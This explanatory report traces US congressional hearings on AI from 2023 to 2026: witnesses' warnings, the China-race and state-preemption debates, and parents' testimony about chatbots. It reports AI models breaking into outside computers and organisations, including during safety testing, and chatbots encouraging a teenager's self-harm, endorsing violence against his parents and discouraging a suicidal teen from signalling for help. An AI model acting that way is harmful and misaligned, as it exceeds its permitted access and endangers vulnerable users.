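Stuart Russell supported licensing and a new agency. He also proposed that regulators remove from the market any system that broke into other computers, copied itself, defamed real people or helped terrorists make biological weapons, until its developer could show that the behavior would never recur. Companies would then have to understand their products or risk going out of business. This is a stronger incentive than a fine, but it works only if the company can withdraw the system. Dario Amodei pointed out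 that once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can no longer monitor or change it. Russell's more radical answer was that computers should run only programs they can first prove safe, whereas they now run any program not known to be unsafe.

### What the senators asked about

After hearing testimony about pandemics and AI escaping human control, Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Amodei talked about labelling AI-generated material. Russell described software that could read everything a person had posted online, write disinformation tailored to that person, and do the same for a million people "before lunch".

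Hawley asked who owned Anthropic. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10 per cent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. Hawley called control of AI by a few corporations the "true nightmare". He followed up on Amodei's point about the supply chain by asking about Chinese components and a possible invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He then read from that day's Wall Street Journal about Kenyan contractors who had been paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

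Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and scam calls that imitate a grandchild's voice. Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' income. Of the four senators who asked questions, only Blumenthal asked about biological weapons or loss of control, and not until the second round.

He told the witnesses they all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away and was "perhaps just a couple of years away", though none of them had said so. Amodei had estimated that misuse of biology was two to three years away and said autonomous systems would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio repeated that it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

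Blumenthal adopted several of the remedies. All three witnesses nodded when he raised a duty to report dangerous incidents. He also asked about "safety brakes" that would shut a system down, and wanted Congress to set qualifications for the people who test models. He questioned the witnesses about openly published models, which all three thought would become more dangerous as they improved. Nobody followed up on Bengio's hundredfold estimate or Russell's proposal for redesigning computers, or raised the possibility that testing a dangerous model might itself cause harm.

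Accounts of the Senate Judiciary hearing on July 25, 2023, differed according to the writers' interests. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised a substantive discussion of existential risk. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, described the time spent on the subject as surprisingly long. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office began its summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, with election security. Senator Josh Hawley's office began its own, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with Big Tech, supply chains and jobs sent abroad.

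Catastrophic risk appeared in an official title on 6 December 2023, when Schumer held his eighth Insight Forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The forum was not a hearing. Bengio and Russell both submitted statements, and *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) drew on Russell's July testimony. Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, went further than either had in July. He argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

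### "Insiders' Perspectives", 17 September 2024

Fourteen months after Amodei testified, Blumenthal and Hawley called four witnesses who had left or criticised the large companies, and no company representative testified alongside them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

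The first problem Blumenthal discussed in detail was commercial pressure. He said companies that had promised safeguards were cutting corners in a "gold rush", and that this had led to election interference, sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren and voice-cloning fraud. He then presented AGI as a more frightening prospect.

The witnesses largely agreed about how companies behave. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), published by Tech Policy Press, Toner said that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve releases, but that Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to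 do.

Harris compared regulators to a bear that eats only the slowest runner, so a technology company needs only to find a competitor that is behaving worse. He and Mitchell also said that safety staff seldom rise to positions of power because managers promote people for what they launch, and nobody can prove that a safety team prevented a disaster.

Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and asked Toner whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be described that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She said she had serious concerns if the company's fastest forecasts of progress were right, and fewer if they were wrong.

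The hearing's most specific proposal concerned whistleblowers. Saunders said OpenAI had made departing staff sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that those who refused would lose their shares. The company had said in May 2024, after press reports, that it would not enforce those terms. Toner noted that a gap in protection would remain even without such agreements, because American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking by an employer, and very little law covered AI safety. An employee who saw a company skip a safety test might have nothing illegal to report. Saunders wanted protection for people who report serious risks to the public, whether or not the conduct is illegal, and a government office with the expertise to assess their reports.

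Toner also asked for disclosure by developers of high-stakes systems, outside audits, research on measurement, more technical staff in government and clear liability. Harris recommended licensing, liability and hidden markers in AI-generated content, all of which were in the legislative framework Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

The witnesses disagreed about AGI. Toner said many people inside the leading companies expected AI as capable as people within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be one to three years away. She said many of them believed it could at worst cause human extinction. Saunders thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for a machine to have human-level intelligence. She thought pursuing AGI might itself be misguided, because a system built for one known task is easier to test and control. Harris told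 Blumenthal that the date "might not be that important".

### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. In March 2023 she and three other authors had criticised the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that imagined futures, whether utopian or apocalyptic, distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power. On this view, warnings of extinction even flatter the industry by making its products sound all-powerful.

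Leach makes a related case from all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings, which she coded statement by statement. She found that speculation about the future, above all about cures for cancer and solutions to climate change, made existing harms seem acceptable, such as automated fraud against older people and pollution that falls heavily on Black communities. She also noted that Blumenthal thought superhuman AI could be a couple of years away but said a pause was not going to happen. However, Leach mainly criticizes the promise of benefits, and she gives representative quotations without counting them, so her study cannot show how much time warnings of catastrophe took from other topics.

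Most of the questions in the July 2023 transcript, however, were about elections, fraud, privacy, musicians and foreign workers, even though the witnesses had come to discuss biology and control. The critics have a better case on racial bias, which had been the subject of entire hearings in 2019 but which no senator asked about in July 2023 or September 2024. Even so, elections, the power of large companies and harm to children had displaced it far more than rogue machines had.

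Harris made the best reply to the objection. He is a sociologist who had worked on bias and deepfakes, and Russell had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. He could not decide whether they were right about the danger, but he found almost no disagreement on policy, because they also wanted liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content. Toner likewise thought her own list of policies would be useful whether or not powerful systems arrived soon. Bengio had argued that the two kinds of harm share a cause, since a face recognition system that fails on Black faces and a machine that resists being switched off both do something their designers did not intend. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also named discrimination and extinction together. Aguirre (2023) wrote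 in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* that advanced AI could worsen the harms people already suffered and create new ones.

The reply holds for liability and disclosure, but it is weaker where lawmakers must choose what a rule targets. A licence that applies only above a certain amount of computing would cover the systems Bengio feared. It would miss Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that needed less computing to train, which Harris wanted websites to remove because its training data included images of child sexual abuse. Tests for bias in hiring software do nothing to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Congress also has limited time and regulators have limited staff, so the order in which they take up these issues matters even when everyone agrees that all of them need attention.

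Views on openly published models did not follow the split between the two camps. Bengio wanted companies to stop releasing the largest ones because of weapons and disinformation, and Harris opposed exempting them from AI laws largely because of abuse images. Mitchell shared many of Harris's concerns but worked for Hugging Face, which hosts such models. She favoured degrees of openness, with identity checks or training required for riskier models.

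### The predictions in late 2026

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Period covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Without safeguards, AI could supply every missing step for a biological weapon | Two to three years, to July 2026 | Developers have tightened safeguards; no large attack using AI is publicly known |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI | A few years to two decades, to about 2043 | Still open |
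| Blumenthal, July 2023 | Superhuman AI | "Perhaps" a couple of years, to about 2025 | Did not happen in that time |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI is plausible; at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous | About three years, to September 2027 | Still open |

Amodei forecast what models would be able to do without safeguards, so the absence of an attack does not prove him wrong. In May 2025, 22 months after he testified, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with only basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution with one of its products two months later. These decisions fit the direction and timing of the forecast, but they do not establish that a model could supply all the missing pieces, and Anthropic was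 judging its own prediction.

Saunders used the same economic definition of AGI as Brockman had in 2018, and the Remote Labor Index measures it fairly closely. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent. AGI on Saunders's definition has not arrived, but after such a rise in thirteen months, his three-year timeline no longer looks far-fetched.

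Bengio's range is wide enough to include the forecasts of people who disagree sharply. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Russell's examples are now outdated. Three years after he pointed to language models' trouble with addition and doubted their capacity for cumulative discovery, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI (November 2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. His narrower central claim, that more data and computing would not be enough by themselves, is harder to judge because developers have since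 added other methods, including long periods of training by trial and error.

Russell had asked for a shutdown mechanism that would operate if a system broke into other computers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had done so four times, all during safety testing, the stage at which Amodei and the senators had expected to catch such behaviour. The research group METR, in an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, still thought the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.

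## Hearings in 2025: the race with China and harm to children

Republicans won the White House and the Senate in November 2024 and kept the House, so they chaired all the committees in the new Congress. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI as soon as he took office in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost. Some policymakers called the release a "Sputnik moment", according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In April a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek alone.

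Over the next five months, Republicans disagreed about how to treat AI companies. Chairs who described AI as a race with China wanted fewer rules for the companies, while Josh Hawley, who described it as a danger to children, wanted them taken to court.

| Date and title | Chair | Witnesses | First problem the chair explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May, "Winning the AI Race" | Ted Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee) | Four technology executives | China could win the race |
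| 21 May, "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership" | Gus Bilirakis (House Energy and Commerce subcommittee) | A business lobby, a free-market think tank, an investor, a critic of the industry | Heavy rules could hand the lead to China |
| 16 September, "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" | Josh Hawley (Senate Judiciary subcommittee) | Three parents, a children's advocacy group, a psychologist | Companies harm children for profit |
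| 17 September, "Shaping Tomorrow" | Nancy Mace (House Oversight subcommittee) | A trade association, two think tanks | Adversaries could set the standards |

Bilirakis began by mentioning that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he said existing laws dealt with that and moved on to China.

### "Winning the AI Race", 8 May 2025

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing's purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. This framing assumed that the barriers should be removed.

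When Cruz chaired the first AI hearing in 2016, he raised China near the end of his opening statement. In 2025 he raised it within a minute but then talked mostly about Europe, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet. He credited the American technology boom to Congress's decisions in the 1990s to deregulate telecommunications and stop states from taxing internet access. Europe had regulated instead, and he said that the two economies had been about the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 per cent larger.

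Cruz accused Biden of copying Europe, and accused state legislatures of copying Biden. He dismissed even official guidance on best practices as "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out products while the government suspends some rules.

Cruz himself attributed the growth gap between the United States and Europe to technology and to shale oil and gas, and the shale boom owed nothing to light internet rules. The United States was also racing China, not Europe. China's government had issued rules for generative AI in 2023, as the Tennessee Republican Diana Harshbarger mentioned in the House two weeks after Cruz spoke. Cruz offered evidence that Europe, with its heavy rules, had fallen behind the United States, but none that China was catching up because its rules were light.

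The four witnesses' companies did business with one another. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that his company worked with the other three witnesses: Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

Altman set aside his script to tell a story about learning to program in an attic in St Louis. Under questioning, he asked for faster permits for data centres and power supply, more chips made in America, visas for the best researchers, and certainty about what data OpenAI could use for training. Su asked above all that companies be free to build computing capacity as fast as they wished. She also wanted simple export rules, more engineers and more chip factories. Intrator wanted the same rules everywhere, because a company that has built a data centre cannot move it when a state changes its laws.

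Smith wanted money for basic research, support for exports and a lot of training, especially of electricians. He also made the most precise complaint about regulation, one that could be addressed without any decision about AI safety. He said Microsoft could usually get state and local building permits in six to nine months, but a federal permit for building on wetlands took 18 to 24 months.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what the race was actually for. Smith had said that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78 per cent of people live in neither China nor the United States. Su warned that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. Both therefore welcomed Trump's plan to drop a Biden rule limiting how many chips about 120 countries could buy. This version of the race suits exporters, but a senator who worried mainly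 about Chinese weapons could have used the race to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. The witnesses accepted that some controls were necessary.

Most Democrats accepted that there was a race and argued about how to win it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member, wanted research funding, alliances with other democracies instead of tariffs, and technical standards from NIST. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said that Trump's cuts to research would do the damage that China could not. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who had proposed a federal AI commission in 2017, wanted AI companies to pay the people whose work they trained on. He said that how the country won mattered because it was racing so that American values would prevail.

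Ed Markey of Massachusetts was the main exception. He asked about the water and electricity that data centres use, then about algorithms that deny people mortgages or jobs. Altman and Smith agreed that algorithms could discriminate. Markey wanted companies to check for bias before release, but said Altman had recently advised the government to respond to problems as they emerged.

No senator asked about biological weapons or models that resist control, both of which Blumenthal's witnesses had raised in July 2023. Smith mentioned engineering pandemics only as a use that chip export rules should forbid. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he worried less about Skynet with the four witnesses in charge.

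### Altman's change of position

In May 2023 Altman asked senators to set up an agency that would license the most capable models. In May 2025 Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Part of the difference comes from the question, because Cruz had asked about several things at once, including European rules and a California bill that he compared to a vehicle registration office for AI models. He said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, not to ask permission. In 2023 Altman had wanted to exempt small companies and had warned that a badly designed agency could slow the country down,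 so he could condemn the combination Cruz described without contradicting himself.

But Altman took none of his several chances to bring back his own proposal, and nobody at the hearing read his 2023 testimony back to him. Schatz pointed out that no Democrat on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of it going too far. Cantwell asked the witnesses whether NIST should set standards, a much milder measure than licensing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the other three said yes and Altman said, "I don't think we need it." He later said that the industry should work out standards first and officials could then adopt them.

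The change of president probably made it easier for Altman to argue against regulation. Trump had announced Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project with several partners, in his first week in office. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators at the May hearing as largely friendly and deferential. A proposal for a licensing agency would have annoyed both the White House and the committee chair. But OpenAI had opposed the California bill in August 2024, while Biden was still president. It argued then that Washington should regulate the largest models, which was consistent with Altman's 2023 position, so the company was already resisting a particular law but had not yet given up on federal rules.

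OpenAI's interests had changed too. In 2023 it was a young company with a popular product and little to ask of Congress. By 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and the company needed more land, power, chips and permits than any company could arrange without the government's help. It also had experience of waiting for regulators. Altman told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that his staff had a joke about announcing great new features that were "not available in the EU". Delay hurt OpenAI more than it had in 2023, and Chinese competitors were closer.

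This seems the strongest explanation, since it also accounts for Altman's lack of enthusiasm for voluntary standards, which Cruz's questions had not forced him to express. Even so, Altman told Klobuchar that he favoured risk-based regulation, and told John Hickenlooper of Colorado that outside testers had found problems his own staff had missed.

In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI rules. Altman was not sure what that meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach with a light touch. Smith said that federal leadership would help, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". About an hour earlier, he had warned against requiring approval before release, particularly at the state level. Nobody asked him to explain the difference, but he may have meant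 that companies should submit to a review without needing permission to release.

### Whether Congress should stop the states

House Republicans were already writing the learning period into law. In mid-May the Energy and Commerce Committee added to Trump's budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. On 21 May one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation that became a debate about the moratorium.

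Three of the four witnesses favoured it to some degree: Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute; and Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic. The fourth was Amba Kak, who helped run the AI Now Institute, the research group that Meredith Whittaker had co-founded.

The official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), contains the fullest statement of both cases. Supporters first pointed out that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, each with its own definitions and duties. Thierer said that American companies risked being squeezed between European and Californian regulators. Bhargava argued that the burden would fall on small companies, because large ones had "buildings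 full of lawyers". Heather added that even Europe, which supporters held up as a warning, would never let its member states write separate AI rules.

Thierer also argued that people would not lose protection, because laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices also applied to AI, as Massachusetts's attorney general had said. He pointed out that Governor Jared Polis of Colorado was uneasy about the best-known state law, which covered discrimination by AI. Polis signed it in 2024, then called it complex and asked Congress to override it.

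Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force, defended the moratorium's ten-year length as a way to pressure Congress, though he would have preferred a pause of only months. He thought Congress had failed to pass a national privacy law because states that already had privacy laws defended them, and he wanted to act before the same thing happened with AI. When members said the moratorium would cancel consumer protections, he replied that states could still enforce any law that did not single out AI.

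Kak answered by citing an algorithm that had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She said about half of the state bills concerned deepfakes, and that states had acted on those well before Congress did. She also said many customers of AI companies were small businesses, which needed protection from false claims about the products. The Colorado law, she said, required little more than disclosure and an assessment of the effects in areas such as hiring and health care.

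Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that 50 different laws were bad for business and consumers, but objected that a moratorium would make a national law less likely. She had the better argument on this point, because companies wanted a federal law largely to get rid of state laws, and the moratorium would have done that for ten years without requiring anything of them in return. Obernolte could reply that states would then have pressed hard for a federal law, but he had just said that technology policy needed both parties, and the party in control had no bill ready. The failure to pass a federal privacy law does not settle the question, because members disagreed about its cause. Obernolte blamed the states, Trahan blamed company lobbying and Republican leaders, and Bilirakis recalled that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier version.

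The claim that existing law was enough had a similar weakness. A general law against deception might allow a lawsuit after someone has been harmed, but it would not oblige a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A state law that required this would single out AI and fall under the moratorium. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, pointed out that Obernolte's own task force had recommended a study of preemption and precise definitions, whereas the moratorium covered automated decision systems of every kind.

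The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Cruz and Thierer both cited as a precedent, was also narrower than they implied. Congress originally passed it for three years, not the ten that Cruz mentioned, and it barred certain taxes without affecting state laws on safety or fraud.

Some of the evidence about Europe was weak too. One of Bhargava's examples of overreach was a requirement that training data be "free of errors", which no real dataset is, but the European Union's AI Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". In his stronger example, one of the European companies his firm had backed sent regulators material on three models for an audit and heard nothing for more than a year. Trahan argued that immigration, research funding and forgiving bankruptcy laws explained more of America's lead than light regulation did, and Bhargava agreed that all of these mattered.

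The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July, but the argument continued. On 17 September Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association asked Mace's subcommittee for the same ten-year pause, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). The next day a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Its chair, the California Republican Darrell Issa, said the country could not produce the next generation of AI "with a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025).

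Three witnesses again argued for preemption: Thierer, the law fellow Kevin Frazier and David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank. The fourth was Neil Richards, a law professor. According to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, Thierer now proposed that Congress either pass a general moratorium or override only particular kinds of state law, such as those on the most capable models and on bias in algorithms.

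The narrower option answers some of Pallone's objection, since states could keep their laws on deepfakes or chatbots. It is also easier to defend, because a developer cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state. It does less for laws on bias, which often concern a local employer or landlord. However, StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* reports testimony at the hearing that broad preemption would be "reckless".

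### Thierer's comparison of 2023 and 2025

Thierer testified at four House hearings on AI between April and September 2025. His *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025), written between the third and the fourth, compared Altman's two Senate hearings to show how Congress had changed. He described the debate of May 2023 as "far more fear-based", with senators and witnesses proposing new agencies, licences and audits. Two years later, he wrote, the race with China was the dominant concern and the main dispute was over state regulation. He thought companies had changed their approach partly because the White House had.

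Thierer is right about the change in tone between those two hearings, and his explanation of Altman's shift is plausible. But he was a participant who wanted the change to continue, and the pair of hearings he chose exaggerates it. A Democrat chaired the 2023 hearing, in a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, while a Republican chaired the 2025 hearing, in the Commerce Committee, which focuses on industry. Comparing hearings within either committee would show less change. On Commerce, Cruz had already argued for American leadership over China in 2016. On Judiciary, Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies both as ranking member in May 2023 and as a chair in September 2025.

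Alarm about advanced AI also persisted in Republican-led hearings. At Mace's hearing in September, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told members that the leading companies were seriously trying to build superintelligence. He cited measurements by METR showing that the length of tasks AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. The latest model could do work that took an engineer two hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings, or eight to 14 months, would bring models to a full working day. Models reached that point in 2026. Hammond presented government monitoring of the most capable systems as a national security measure, so his proposal fitted the competition frame even though the danger he described belonged to the catastrophic-risk frame.

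### "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", 16 September 2025

Children had come up briefly at Cruz's hearing. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Altman, who had recently become a father, that he presumably did not want his child's best friend to be an AI bot. "I do not," Altman said. He added that people were increasingly turning to AI for emotional support, and that OpenAI would protect children more strictly if it could be sure who was a child. The month before, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT for emotional support had taken his own life. The case became public in August, when his parents sued.

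His father, Matthew Raine, was one of three parents who testified to Hawley's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism four months later. Two had lost a son, and the third, who appeared as Jane Doe, had a son in residential care.

Hawley opened by saying that the companies harmed children for one reason, "profit". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted most of people's friends to be AI. The ranking member, Durbin, compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which he had fought for decades. He was preparing a bill that would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their products caused.

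Jane Doe, a mother of four from East Texas, said her autistic son had downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, when it was listed as suitable for ages 12 and up. She had limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media, but within months he stopped eating properly, lost 20 pounds, had daily panic attacks and cut himself in front of the family. She later found that chatbots had sent him sexual messages, encouraged him to hurt himself, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to the screen time limits.

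Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14 in 2024. Kak and several Democrats had already cited his case to argue against the moratorium at the House hearing in May. Garcia said that a Character.AI chatbot had acted as his romantic partner and that other chatbots had falsely claimed to be licensed therapists. When he wrote about suicide, the chatbot did not tell him that it was a machine or direct him to a person who could help. In their last exchange, it urged him to "come home".

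Raine's son Adam began using ChatGPT for homework, and over six months it became his closest confidant. Raine said it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, the chatbot told him not to leave it. Raine accused OpenAI of cutting months of safety testing for the model, GPT-4o, to a week to beat competitors. He wanted Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model.

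The parents were suing the companies, and no court had yet decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Three cases also cannot establish how common such harm is. But the parents had the messages, and a product that responds to a suicidal child in this way is defective whatever else was happening in the child's life.

They also explained why existing legal remedies were hard to use. Character.AI argued that Jane Doe's son had agreed at 15 to terms that sent disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said that the company had called her son's last messages trade secrets, so her lawyers could read them but she could not. It had also argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote, an argument the court had so far rejected. Thierer and Obernolte had told the House in May that people could rely on general laws. These families were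 doing so, and the companies had responded by disputing whether those laws applied.

Two experts spoke about children outside the three families. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for parents, said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37 per cent of parents knew that their children used AI. Common Sense Media staff and Stanford researchers had created test accounts posing as 14-year-olds. When the testers told Meta's chatbot about suicidal thoughts, it gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five, and once it offered to join in. The tests do not measure how often real teenagers get such responses, but the failures were basic enough to matter at almost any frequency.

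Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, explained why teenagers might be especially vulnerable. During puberty the brain becomes very sensitive to approval before it is good at self-control, and chatbots agree with nearly everything. Teenagers who spend their time with chatbots may get too little practice at disagreement and compromise. He said research linked poor social skills to later mental and physical illness. The claim that chatbots would weaken those skills was an inference, and few of these products had existed long enough for anyone to test it. He also worried about talking toys for toddlers, companies' use of children's private conversations, and deepfake pornography. He wanted Congress to forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as psychologists and to make them disclose regularly that they were not human.

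No company sent a witness. Hawley said he had invited Zuckerberg personally and asked the other companies to send representatives. He could present their absence as a refusal to answer, but it also left senators with nobody to ask how the safeguards worked or why they had failed. Cruz's committee heard from four executives but from nobody who spoke for people their products had harmed. Cruz was a member of Hawley's subcommittee, but the official record does not list him among the seven senators present.

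### Why both parties agreed about chatbots

Durbin attributed this to the families who had come to tell senators what had happened to them, which had made a distant issue personal. He recalled that the Judiciary Committee, from its most conservative member to its most liberal, had voted unanimously for bills on children's safety online.

The stories also appealed to each party's existing beliefs. Hawley asked Jane Doe about her family's churchgoing and how the chatbot had turned her son against it. For a conservative, the company had come between parents and their child. He also stressed that she had followed all the usual advice about screen time, which answered the argument that parents should be more careful. For Durbin, a former trial lawyer, the same facts described a dangerous product and a company that had put sales first.

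Members could agree on lawsuits as a remedy because they required no new agency, so Republicans who disliked regulators could support them. Members also did not have to decide what a chatbot was allowed to say about politics, the issue that had divided the House Intelligence Committee over deepfakes in 2019. Garcia, Jane Doe and Durbin compared chatbots with cars or cigarettes, products that Congress had made safer without abolishing their industries.

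In September, neither senator mentioned China in an opening statement, and neither did any of the witnesses. Garcia spoke instead of a race between companies, saying that Character.AI's founders had hurried their product out "to win a race for profit". She blamed that haste for the product being unsafe. Witnesses at Cruz's hearing in May had described speed as the country's advantage, and Su had told senators that the main thing was to "run faster".

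The two frames led to opposing requests about state AI laws. Torney asked Congress to protect states' right to write their own AI policies, and to require age checks, testing and limits on companion apps for under-18s. The next day, Fabrizio asked another subcommittee to suspend state AI laws for ten years. Under the moratorium as Obernolte had described it, the parents could have continued their lawsuits, because those rested on general laws about dangerous products and wrongful death, but states could not have enforced laws written specifically to keep companion chatbots away from children.

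## Hearings in 2026: AI agents that attacked outside systems

At a hearing Hawley held in September 2025, parents told him about chatbots that had harmed their children. A year later he held a hearing on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. He called it because several agents had broken into organisations that had never used them. Both times he argued that the companies that made the products should pay for the damage. In between, other Republican chairs held hearings on what AI could do for the economy.

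| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Led by | Speakers | Main frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hearing, "Less Hype, More Help" | Ted Budd, Republican (Senate Commerce subcommittee) | Three companies, a think tank | Innovation |
| 16 April | Roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" | Eric Burlison, Republican (House Oversight subcommittee) | Executives, academics, think tanks | No single one |
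| 4 June | Hearing, "The AI Security Landscape" | Andy Ogles, Republican (House Homeland Security subcommittee) | Google, an industry body, a security start-up, a policy analyst | Competition |
| 16 September | Private briefing for senators | Bernie Sanders, independent | Three prominent critics and investigators | Catastrophic risk |
| 30 September | Hearing, "Rogue AI" | Josh Hawley, Republican (Senate Homeland Security subcommittee) | Three AI safety groups, a law professor, a security company | Catastrophic risk |
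| 1 December | Hearing, "Innovation at Work" | Jay Obernolte, Republican (House Science subcommittee) | Two biotechnology companies, a veterans' organisation, a mathematician | Innovation |

### "Less Hype, More Help", 3 March

Budd, a North Carolina senator, chaired the Commerce subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness. The hearing's full title was "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here meant fewer accidents and fewer missed diagnoses. The day before the hearing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the research group whose Merve Hickok had testified to the House in 2023, wrote to the committee to ask for formal safety standards, using the word in its other sense.

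Budd opened with China, which he thought was "in a prime position to diffuse AI quickly and broadly", according to *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*, an article from the political news service Legis1. His opening fits the competition frame, but most of the testimony was about benefits. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, told senators that an estimated 800,000 Americans a year die or are left permanently disabled after diagnostic errors. Brittany Ng of the engineering company Siemens reported that industrial AI had halved the time machines stood idle. Siemens sells the technology, and nobody on the panel was in a position to dispute her figure.

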